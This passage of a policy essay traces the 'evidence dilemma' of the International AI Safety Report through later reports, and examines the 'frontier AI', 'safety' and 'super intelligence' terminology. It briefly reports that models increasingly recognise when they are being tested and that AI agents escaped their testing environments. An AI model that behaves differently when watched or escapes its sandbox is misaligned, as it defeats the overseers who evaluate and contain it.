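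The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already identified smoking as a cause of lung cancer, so the doctor was disputing evidence that existed. For some AI risks, little evidence exists. The history of tobacco shows that people can demand evidence in bad faith, but not that everyone who demands it does.

A more serious problem with a high standard of evidence is that it may be impossible to meet for an unprecedented harm until the harm has occurred. Casper and colleagues note that any forecast of future marginal risk will be partly speculative. In the bank example, a government that insists on proof before introducing the check has in effect decided to wait, even if p is 0.5.

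Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can estimate p. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024) they rejected attempts to put a probability on catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they recommended that governments concentrate on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from unexpected harm. Bengio and colleagues also describe resilience, including stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats.

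Resilience often helps even if the feared risk never appears. Suppose the second identity check also prevents 15 million euros of ordinary fraud. Its net cost falls to 5 million, and acting now becomes cheaper than waiting even at q = 0.8, at 55 million against 60.4 million. If the check prevented 20 million of ordinary fraud, it would pay for itself, and the government would not need to estimate p.

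But few measures are that convenient. Resilience also makes banks and hospitals pay to protect themselves from risks that developers helped to create, and it does little against a disaster from which society could not recover. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that restricting powerful AI is unreliable because the technology spreads, so society will need defences anyway.

But a government still has to choose, despite their doubts about probability. If the government in the example waits when q is 0.5, it is acting as if p were below about 0.08, even if it has never estimated p.

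People on all sides of this dispute helped produce the Safety Report. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were in the writing group for both the 2025 and 2026 editions, and Narayanan was a senior adviser to both. All four could probably accept a description of the two mistakes more easily than advice on which one to risk.

### Whether it is really a dilemma

A strict dilemma has only two options, both bad. Governments usually have more than two options for AI, and the 2025 edition also calls the choice a "trade-off". It mentions two approaches that might make the choice easier: measures that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, and rules that require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

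These approaches treat missing evidence in opposite ways. Suppose tests cannot show whether a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. A company that needs safeguards only if there is evidence of danger can release the model without them, while a company that needs evidence of safety before release has to hold the model back. Under both approaches, someone still has to choose between acting early and waiting, but they choose in advance, when there is more time to think and no particular product is at stake.

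Measures that depend on evidence of danger are already common. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most of these probably include "if-then" commitments, as such frameworks typically do. For example, a company might promise to add a safeguard if a model passes a certain test of dangerous skills. But some companies added safeguards that year because tests on biological weapons were inconclusive, which is closer to requiring evidence of safety.

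If-then commitments are only as good as the tests they rely on. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a test could miss a dangerous capability. Some risks have no obvious test. For example, no laboratory test before release can show whether ten years with AI tutors will weaken children's ability to think for themselves.

Requiring evidence of safety works in older industries. The interim report cites nuclear power, where operators must keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances about AI. If a government demanded them today, no company could release an advanced model, so the requirement would be the most drastic form of early action.

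Another option is to make rules easier to reverse, for instance by giving them expiry dates. The EU's decision to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, less than two years after the Act entered into force, suggests that AI rules are not always as entrenched as the 2026 executive summary warns. However, companies may delay complying with a rule they expect to change, and those that prepared early may have wasted money.

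The choice remains very hard when one option is irreversible. Suppose the company with the unclear test results wants to publish its model for anyone to download. Incident reports would come too late, because nobody could recall the copies. Collingridge's advice favours a delay, which the company can end whenever it likes. But during a delay, researchers and poorer organisations would have to do without a useful tool, and the tests might be just as unclear in six months, when the government would face the same decision again.

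Most decisions about AI are easier than this one. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, costs fairly little, a government can repeal it, and the reports may be useful even if the worst fears turn out to be wrong. A minister who cites the evidence dilemma to postpone such a duty is using a shortage of evidence to justify prolonging that shortage.

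## How the evidence dilemma spread and changed

Writing of the Safety Report's first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared in January, OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, which beat every earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note to the UK government's edition saying that the results could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks. He thought they underlined a difficulty the report had already identified: policymakers often have to weigh new advances without much scientific evidence. In its key findings, the report called this an "evidence dilemma", in quotation marks.

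Over the next two years, the phrase "evidence dilemma" appeared in a company's research paper, a report for the governor of California, a UN assessment and a policy blog. Some writers still used it to mean both the danger of acting on weak evidence and the danger of waiting too long, while others used it only for the danger of waiting.

### California quotes both sides

A Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety cited the Safety Report's evidence dilemma in April 2025. The company had been an industry reviewer of the report's January edition, so its researchers could easily have come across the phrase there.

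California made more substantial use of it. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. He also asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, for a report on suitable guardrails. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

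*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) built "directly upon" the Safety Report for its account of AI's capabilities and risks. It quoted the Safety Report's description of the dilemma almost in full, including both dangers, but left out the sentences about solutions that come next, which in the January edition cover early warning systems and risk management frameworks.

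Bommasani and colleagues proposed a different remedy. They wrote that the gaps in the evidence "motivate our exploration of evidence-generating mechanisms", such as public transparency, access for outside researchers and reports of harm after a product's release. For example, if several hospitals report that the same chatbot has suggested dangerous doses of a drug, a medicines regulator might be able to act on the pattern under its existing powers. If no agency has such powers, the legislature can at least see from the reports which powers are missing. Legal protection for outside evaluators helps earlier in the process, because researchers can look for flaws in a model without fearing legal action from the company.

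Bommasani and colleagues also widened what counts as evidence. In medicine, evidence-based policy often prioritises randomised trials. They thought the science of AI was too immature for that, so they included historical comparisons, simulations and deliberate attempts to make systems fail. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm.

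Accepting more kinds of evidence makes the dilemma milder, since governments will less often have none. It also shifts some of the disagreement to how to interpret that evidence. A simulated attack is only as reliable as its assumptions, and Bommasani and colleagues conceded that no two cases of technological change are entirely parallel. Two officials who agree that history counts as evidence could still disagree about whether AI companies resemble the tobacco industry or the makers of seat belts.

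California's scholars adopted the Safety Report's evidence dilemma and its three categories of risk, but called the technology "foundation models". They mentioned the Safety Report's term, "general-purpose artificial intelligence", only in a footnote, as a name that others use, most notably in the EU's AI Act.

### The UN keeps one side

The UN panel used the phrase three times in its July 2026 report, and the meaning shifts each time.

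The United Nations' executive summary describes policymakers who need evidence for important decisions but may get it too late. It does not cover what could go wrong if they act early.

The second use comes at the end of a section on measurement. The panel says AI is hard to assess because companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, some models have memorised the answers to public tests, and others may recognise when they are being tested. It then describes possible responses, including harder tests, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. It concludes that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable". The panel uses the phrase to mean little more than a shortage of good measurements, which researchers could reduce, whereas the Safety Report used it to mean a choice that governments face while those measurements are still missing.

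The third use, in the governance chapter, is the closest to the original. The panel says policymakers must either decide "with insufficient scientific grounding now" or wait until it may be too late to intervene, and it cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report. But the panel still names no harm from a badly grounded decision, whereas Bengio and colleagues had warned of "entrenching ineffective interventions".

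The panel had material for the half of the dilemma it left out. Directly after describing the dilemma, it notes that more than 40 types of governance instrument exist and that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. Later it lists their effectiveness among the questions on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Governments may therefore already be adopting measures that do not work. This is very close to the Safety Report's worry about acting early, but the panel presents it as a separate problem.

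The difference between the executive summary and the governance chapter matters more because the two are not available in the same languages. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. An official who reads the documents in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish gets only the summary, which presents delay as the only danger. The text on the web page describes the problem as an "evidence challenge" and also leaves out the downside of acting early.

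The United Nations' *AI explained*, an explainer on the UN in India website, changed the idea again. It says policymakers need reliable data "before introducing regulations", but by the time they have enough, the technology "may already have moved on". The panel had worried that evidence would arrive after the harm, while the concern in *AI explained* is that the evidence will describe outdated technology. A government that fears irreversible harm has a reason to act sooner, while one that fears outdated evidence might prefer rules that don't depend on the details of particular models.

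The explainer's first half is also stricter than anything in the panel's report, because it makes data a precondition for regulation. Taken literally, the explainer implies that governments can never regulate, because they may not do so without evidence and will never have current evidence. The writer almost certainly did not mean this, since the subtitle is "Why the world needs to act now".

### Later users and their versions

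Unlike some other short versions, One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, an issue of a weekly newsletter about AI, kept both halves of the idea. It took the phrase from the 2026 edition and called the dilemma a "balancing act". It said that perfect evidence isn't always available, and that acting without enough of it "carries risks of its own".

On 4 December 2026 the phrase appeared on OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) responded to incidents in which AI agents had escaped their testing environments. It attributed the dilemma to an "evaluation gap" and to the industry knowing more than policymakers. The January 2025 edition had attributed it to the pace and unpredictability of AI itself. The new causes make the problem look easier to fix, because a government can make companies share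 information but can do little about the pace of discovery.

Régis and colleagues then made a different recommendation, to shift the emphasis from predicting risks to building resilience. They described a guide for policymakers that takes this approach, produced with the support of the Montreal research institute Mila. Even if nobody can estimate how much AI will increase cyberattacks, a government can make hospitals less vulnerable to them and limit how far the damage spreads. The post carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or its members, so it does not show that the organisation has adopted the term.

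| Version | What could go wrong if governments act early | What could go wrong if they wait |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, June 2025, quoting the Safety Report | Measures may be ineffective or unnecessary | Society may be unprepared, or mitigation impossible |
| One Giant Leap, 2026 | Unspecified risks | Perfect evidence may never come |
| United Nations, executive summary, July 2026 | Not mentioned | It may be too late to decide |
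| United Nations, governance chapter, July 2026 | Decisions lack scientific grounding | It may be too late to intervene |
| United Nations, explainer, July 2026 | Not mentioned | The technology may have moved on |
| Régis and colleagues, December 2026 | Decisions rest on limited information | It may be too late to prevent harm |

The middle column gets vaguer after California's direct quotation. The later writers say that the decision would be uncertain, but none says what harm a premature measure might do.

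### What the missing half does to the argument

In the earlier example of the banks, acting now was cheaper if the expected saving on the identity check from waiting was smaller than the expected extra loss from being too late, that is, if C(1 − pq) < p·e·(1 − q)·L.

Someone who leaves out the cost of acting early in effect sets C to zero. This makes the left side zero, so acting now is cheaper whenever there is any chance that the risk is real and the evidence late. In the original figures, with q, the chance that evidence arrives in time, at 0.8, waiting was cheaper, at 61.6 million euros against 70 million for acting. Without the cost of the check, acting comes to 50 million and waiting to 60 million, so the recommendation reverses although the danger is the same.

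Leaving out the possibility that a government waits too long would have the opposite effect. Then q would be 1 and the right side would be zero, so waiting would be cheaper for any measure that costs money, unless the risk were certain. In the example, waiting would cost 52 million and acting now would cost 70 million.

Everyone discussed here who uses the term includes the danger of waiting. The closest to an exception is a sentence from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, on the panel's web page: "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." Taken alone, it sounds like a reason to finish the science before governing, but Guterres was praising the panel for supplying that science.

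People who want governments to wait probably have little use for the phrase "evidence dilemma", because it concedes that waiting is dangerous too. They already have "evidence-based policy", an expression that Casper and colleagues argue was used as a delaying tactic in the disputes over tobacco and fossil fuels. Even the balanced version of the dilemma leans slightly towards action, because it treats deciding on insufficient evidence as a serious option, which someone with a strict standard of proof would reject.

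The UN panel's executive summary omits the drawbacks of acting early, but the governance chapter includes them. This suggests that the panel left them out to keep the summary short rather than to argue for speed. Still, a minister who reads only the summary won't know that half the choice is missing.

### Parliaments and laws

So far, the people using the phrase "evidence dilemma" are researchers, assessors and those who explain reports to the public. It would be more clearly established if legislators used it without first being shown the Safety Report.

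The term "evidence dilemma" would have fitted well in passages of two debates in Britain's House of Lords. On 8 January 2026, one peer warned of the danger of waiting, calling for protection against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and fearing "a window of only, say, five years" in which to provide it (Hansard, 2026). On 4 June 2026, in a debate on AI regulation published by Westminster Brief, another peer denied that regulation and growth are opposed, then recalled that the previous government had "wrestled with the growth versus regulation dilemma".

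"Growth versus regulation" is a competing frame, in which the drawback of acting early is lost business. In the Safety Report's evidence dilemma, the drawback is a rule that doesn't work. More research on AI's dangers would help with that dilemma, but it would not tell a minister how much growth to give up for safety. The evidence dilemma also favours scientists as advisers, whereas growth versus regulation favours economists.

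Two passages can't show that Parliament avoids the phrase, which may appear elsewhere in the same debates. It is also unclear whether the phrase appears in any national strategy or statute. "General-purpose AI" is useful in law because it determines which companies have duties, but "evidence dilemma" is unlikely to appear in a statute because it doesn't identify a company, a product or an obligation. It could more easily appear in a preamble, a minister's speech or the explanation that accompanies a bill. Its absence from the operative part of a law would therefore be weak evidence that it hadn't influenced the people who wrote that law.

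### Borrowing among colleagues

The four tests for a borrowed term give much clearer results for "evidence dilemma" than for "general-purpose AI". The term is missing from the summary and glossary of the interim report of May 2024, and all the later users wrote after January 2025. It is also distinctive, because although two people might independently combine such ordinary words, they would be less likely to apply them to the same problem in AI policy within a few months.

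The California case passes all four tests, because Bommasani and colleagues quote the definition and name the source. The UN panel cites the Safety Report in one of its three uses of the phrase. Régis and colleagues refer to the Safety Report just before the phrase, when they discuss gaps in the evidence, but not at the phrase. Their most likely source is the 2026 edition, because they write of waiting for "conclusive data", as Bengio and colleagues do in that edition's executive summary, whereas the 2025 edition has "stronger evidence".

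The UN explainer attributes the phrase to "experts" and does not mention the Safety Report. Weiss found something similar among officials, who absorbed ideas and forgot where they came from. A civil servant who learned the phrase from the explainer could use it without knowing that the Safety Report exists.

Borrowing is easy to show, but the borrowers are not very independent of the lender. The contributor lists have many names in common:

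| Later text | Worked on the January 2025 edition | Worked on the February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| California report, authors | Rishi Bommasani and Deborah Raji (writers); Percy Liang and Dawn Song (senior advisers) | Bommasani and Scott Singer (writers); Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Elena Cryst (informal reviewers) |
| California report, reviewers of the draft | Yoshua Bengio (chair); Jessica Newman (writer); Arvind Narayanan (senior adviser) | The same three people in the same roles, and at least four informal reviewers |
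| UN panel, members | Bengio (chair); Hoda Heidari (writer); Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf (senior advisers); Balaraman Ravindran (advisory panel) | Bengio (chair); Ludermir and Schölkopf (senior advisers) |
| OECD.AI post, authors | Lee Tiedrich (senior adviser) | Tiedrich (senior adviser) |

The institutions overlap as well. Mila, Bengio's institute, supported the guide behind the OECD.AI post and provides part of the Safety Report's secretariat. A senior UN official, Amandeep Singh Gill, sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition.

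None of this is improper, because AI policy is a small field and a governor who wants good advisers will probably choose people whom other governments have also consulted. Most of the California report's 23 authors had no role in the January edition. But Bommasani's use of a phrase from a report he helped write is weak evidence that a legislator in Sacramento would have found it useful. The newsletter is better evidence that the phrase spread beyond this group, although a newsletter has no power over policy.

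Shared authorship does not explain the changes either. If Bengio brought the phrase to the UN panel, he brought a version with two sides, but only one appears in the 40-member panel's three-page summary.

Some influence may also have run the other way. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues warned that policymakers' early choices can create "enduring path dependencies", which later governments find hard to undo. Eight months later, the stated risk of acting early in the Safety Report had changed from "ineffective or unnecessary" measures to entrenched ones, and the California report's two lead writers were by then in the Safety Report's writing group. The timing and the shared writers are consistent with influence, but the wording differs, and Collingridge had made entrenchment a familiar worry decades earlier, so this remains a guess.

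### From the California report to the California law

California adopted a law on frontier AI in September 2025, three months after the report. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. These provisions resemble recommendations by Bommasani and colleagues, who took no position on any bill but offered their principles to officials who might be "crafting new laws". The governor who signed the law had commissioned the report.

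The California report may well have had instrumental influence on the law, but it is much harder to credit the evidence dilemma with any of that influence. The Safety Report's phrase would have mattered only if the dilemma it describes had led the scholars to recommend transparency, and their recommendation had then changed what legislators did.

The first of these steps is doubtful. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Safety Report for the evidence dilemma but other works for "evidence-generating policy", so they could have recommended such policy without using the term "evidence dilemma". They also note that Illinois and New York were considering bills that would require frontier developers to publish safety protocols and undergo annual third-party audits. California legislators could have copied those bills, or the EU's rules, without having read about the dilemma.

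The second step would need evidence from the legislature, such as drafts of the bill from before and after June 2025, committee analyses, or statements by the bill's sponsors. There would be a good case for the report's influence if a duty to report incidents first appeared in a draft after the report's publication, and a committee justified it by the lack of evidence on AI's harms. Evidence that the Safety Report's frame also mattered would have to include the committee describing its problem as a choice between acting too early and waiting too long, since a committee could easily want incident reports simply to learn what was going wrong.

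## Terms that spread or disappeared for other reasons

Some terms have spread or fallen out of use with little help from assessments. California's 2025 law applies to "frontier" models, a term that companies and the British government brought into use in 2023, before the first edition of the Safety Report. In 2024 and 2025, several governments removed "safety" from the names of AI institutes and summits. In September 2026, President Trump ordered the US executive branch to call AI "super intelligence".

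These three terms can serve as a comparison group for "evidence dilemma" and the rest of the Safety Report's vocabulary. They show how widely a term can spread when a company, a legislature or a president backs it, and where a president's support is not enough to spread it.

### How "frontier AI" began

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A highly capable model that could do nothing dangerous would therefore not have counted.

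Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They defined frontier models as large models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", with no mention of danger.

In October, the British government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose AI models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. The companies' earlier definition said only "exceed" and so, read literally, covered only models better than any that existed. In November, 28 countries and the European Union kept the British wording in the Bletchley Declaration and added certain narrow AI that could cause harm, which would include a specialised biology model.

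The four companies had published the phrase "wide variety of tasks" more than three months before Bletchley. It apparently passed from Bletchley to the Safety Report and then to the UN panel. The phrase is too ordinary to prove much by itself, but the clause about the most advanced models also matches closely. The definition of general-purpose AI in two international assessments therefore probably began, at least in part, as four companies' description of what they make. It may still be a good definition, but officials who borrow it because they think scientists devised it would be partly mistaken.

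The term "frontier AI" has had critics from early on. Gina Helfrich, of the University of Edinburgh, argued in *The Harms of Terminology* (2024) that people should reject it, partly because the metaphor recalls the colonisation of the American West and makes that colonisation sound like heroic exploration.

A more practical problem with the Bletchley wording is that a dangerous model can drop out of the category when newer ones overtake it. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk has the same problem.

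### What counts as frontier in state law

Defining "frontier AI" by comparison with today's best models is awkward in a statute, because a company needs to know whether the law will still cover its model after a competitor releases a better one. Leaving the term undefined might be worse. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* points out that courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their "ordinary meaning", which may differ from what specialists mean.

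California's legislators replaced the comparison with a number. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents, among other duties. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would have only the lighter duties, however capable its model.

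New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, with the same compute threshold as California's law but a different financial test. After Governor Hochul signed it that December, legislators amended it to use California's revenue figure. The laws still differ in some ways. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

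Much of this vocabulary had already appeared in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the model | Covered model ("frontier" only in the bill's title) | Frontier model | Frontier model |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
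| Financial test | Training cost above $100 million | Compute cost above $100 million | Developer's revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| The company's plan | Safety and security protocol | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| The event to report | AI safety incident | Safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| The feared outcome | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |

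In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom objected that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, defines the models it covers using the same compute threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced both bills, kept many of the terms but dropped the most contested obligations. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and the state could have sued them for failing to take reasonable care. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report information.

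The threshold of 10^26 operations predates both bills. It triggered reporting duties under President Biden's October 2023 executive order, since revoked, and is now in the law of two large states.

A fixed number solves the problem of the moving frontier but creates a mismatch with ordinary usage. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the California policy report, defined frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Their examples from March 2025 included R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses about 37 billion parameters at a time, and trained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

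6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold in SB 53. R1's further training would also count under the law, but it is very unlikely to have closed the gap. The governor's advisers called R1 a frontier model, but it almost certainly does not qualify as one under the law he signed three months after their report. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* calls this kind of problem "governance misspecification", in which a law's chosen proxy comes to differ from what legislators wanted to control.

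Congress also uses the term. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that members of both parties support bills that would make frontier developers adopt a risk framework. One of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, has the term in its title, though its Democratic and Republican co-authors may disagree about the duties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the Democrat was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican colleague.

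Once a term has a statutory definition, companies' lawyers and regulators have to use it, and legislators elsewhere can copy it more easily than write their own. An assessment that must stay neutral on policy cannot propose a threshold, so it has no comparable way to establish a term. Assessments could have more influence when officials revise a definition. By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology has to review new evidence and recommend whether to update the definition of "frontier model". The Safety Report's point about compute during use, which a training threshold does not count, is directly relevant to that decision.

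### Governments drop "safety" from their names

The British team that tests advanced AI has had four names. It started in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Three of the names contained a term that was prominent in AI policy when ministers chose it.

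Other bodies and meetings also lost the word "safety".

| | With "safety" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | AI Security Institute, February 2025 |
| American institute | US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 |
| Network of institutes | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024 | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, December 2025 |
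| Summits | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, 2023 | AI Seoul Summit, 2024; AI Action Summit, Paris, 2025; AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 2026 |

Officials gave different reasons for dropping "safety". Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, presented "security" as a clearer focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and as part of a plan for economic growth. In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. Earlier, in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

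"Safety" had come to stand for a political position as well as a field of research. Vance associated it with regulation and delay. Ministers could more easily promote "security" alongside growth, because few voters or companies object to preventing terrorism. France and India, which hosted later summits, also wanted new names to reflect a wider agenda that included investment and development.

### Whether the work changed too

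Kyle said the British institute's work would not change, which was mostly true. It continued to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control. Most researchers would call this work AI safety. But the institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

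The American institute's work changed more. It kept its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and continued to examine risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology abroad. In the autumn of 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that compared them unfavourably with American ones and checked how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. A safety institute could have made the comparison with American models, but checking for government narratives fits the new mission better.

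The name alone does not show how much changed in either country. The British government replaced one word with a near synonym and narrowed the work slightly. The American government replaced the whole idea but kept much of the testing. Someone who counted official uses of "AI safety" would see a sharp fall in both countries and could easily conclude, wrongly, that they had stopped looking for dangerous capabilities.

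The International AI Safety Report kept the word "safety" in its title after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The first full edition came out about two weeks before the renaming. The second came out a year after the first with the same title, although the renamed institute still provided much of the secretariat.

The British government may have had some influence on the Safety Report's contents. It removed bias from the institute's focus, and the report's next edition no longer had a section on bias. But the Safety Report gives other reasons for its narrower scope, and the timing alone is not good evidence that ministers influenced it.

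A government can rename one of its own bodies within a day, but it has much less control over the names others choose. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada did not rename their AI safety institutes when Britain and the United States renamed theirs, and in November 2025 Australia announced a new institute with "safety" in its name. Lau and colleagues reported that, a year later, Democrats and Republicans in the US House of Representatives founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen members had joined.

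An assessment can help preserve a term that some governments have abandoned. Officials from more than 30 countries and organisations still work with a document called the *International AI Safety Report*, and those who want to use the word "safety" can point to it. But the report did not stop Britain, which commissioned it, or the United States from dropping the word.

### "Super intelligence" by executive order

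Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human abilities. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded an advocacy group, describes it as so superhuman that people would find it very hard or impossible to control (The Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*). In September 2026, Trump began applying the term to AI in general, which Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing technical term.

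The executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The same day, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits.

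The order changed the name but not the legal definition. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" means, for now, whatever "artificial intelligence" means in an existing federal statute. That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter, which predicts whether emails are spam, would therefore probably count as "super intelligence" in federal correspondence.

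Agencies complied quickly. The State Department extended "super intelligence" to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language unchanged (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). The Navy gave commanders 30 days to review their websites and presentations (Black Engineer, *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo and web address. Its programmes, tenders and partnerships continued as before (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*).

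The term "frontier" stayed in use after the administration began calling all AI "super intelligence", because it still needed a word for the most advanced kind. The accord's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the order's justification refers to "today's frontier systems", as Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) notes.

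### Two names for the US–China talks

Trump had already used the new term at his September summit with President Xi Jinping. The two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. Washington called this the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue". Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported.

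Trump claimed that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it kept using its own wording.

The difference lasted through the autumn. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaking of a "dialogue with China on SI" in remarks reported on 11 November. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions "that SI makes", while China's official news agency reported that Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported both accounts. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state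 newspaper Global Times, also used "artificial intelligence" throughout.

Even the American government's broadcaster switched between "SI" and "AI". VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* explained that people commonly call super intelligence "artificial intelligence or AI", then referred to "SI companies" in one paragraph and an "AI-driven cyberattack" in another.

This disagreement seems less harmful than the one over "systemic risk", because the two governments know they are using different words for the same thing. Bessent's suggested topics included autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The Safety Report covers all of these under loss of control and malicious use. The diplomats could have got the list from many sources, but the new name did not stop them from discussing the same dangers.

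### How far the new name has spread

Few people outside the executive branch have adopted "super intelligence", even in Trump's own party. A Washington Post analysis found the new term in only about one in 12 online posts about AI by Republican politicians since the order, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Participants in several hours of Federal Reserve panel discussions said "AI" 141 times and "SI" or "super intelligence" 25 times. Over one month, people in all 50 states searched Google for "artificial intelligence" more often than "super intelligence", according to CNN's data analyst, cited in The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*.

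Companies have not jointly adopted the term either. The Free Press Journal reported that Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI "SpaceXSI" and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had embraced the term, but that the technology companies had no explicit agreement to use it. Meta had named a division "Superintelligence Labs" in 2025, well before the order. That name is weak support for Trump's usage, because a company can name a laboratory after something it hopes to build.

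Companies, by contrast, used "frontier" for products they were already selling and then for documents that regulators would read. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish safety frameworks. Meta called its document the *Frontier AI Framework*, and SB 53 later used the same term for the plan every large developer must publish. Legislators may have arrived at such plain words by themselves, but they were writing about documents that already existed. Companies choose the names of these documents, even when an assessment describes them, as the Safety Report does.

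The Republicans' reluctance is unusual for a Trump renaming. Almost all of them adopted "Gulf of America" for the Gulf of Mexico, according to the Post analysis in The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag*. That name was new and had no other meaning, but "super intelligence" already referred to something many voters fear. In a CNN poll in September, 88% of Americans said they were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans.

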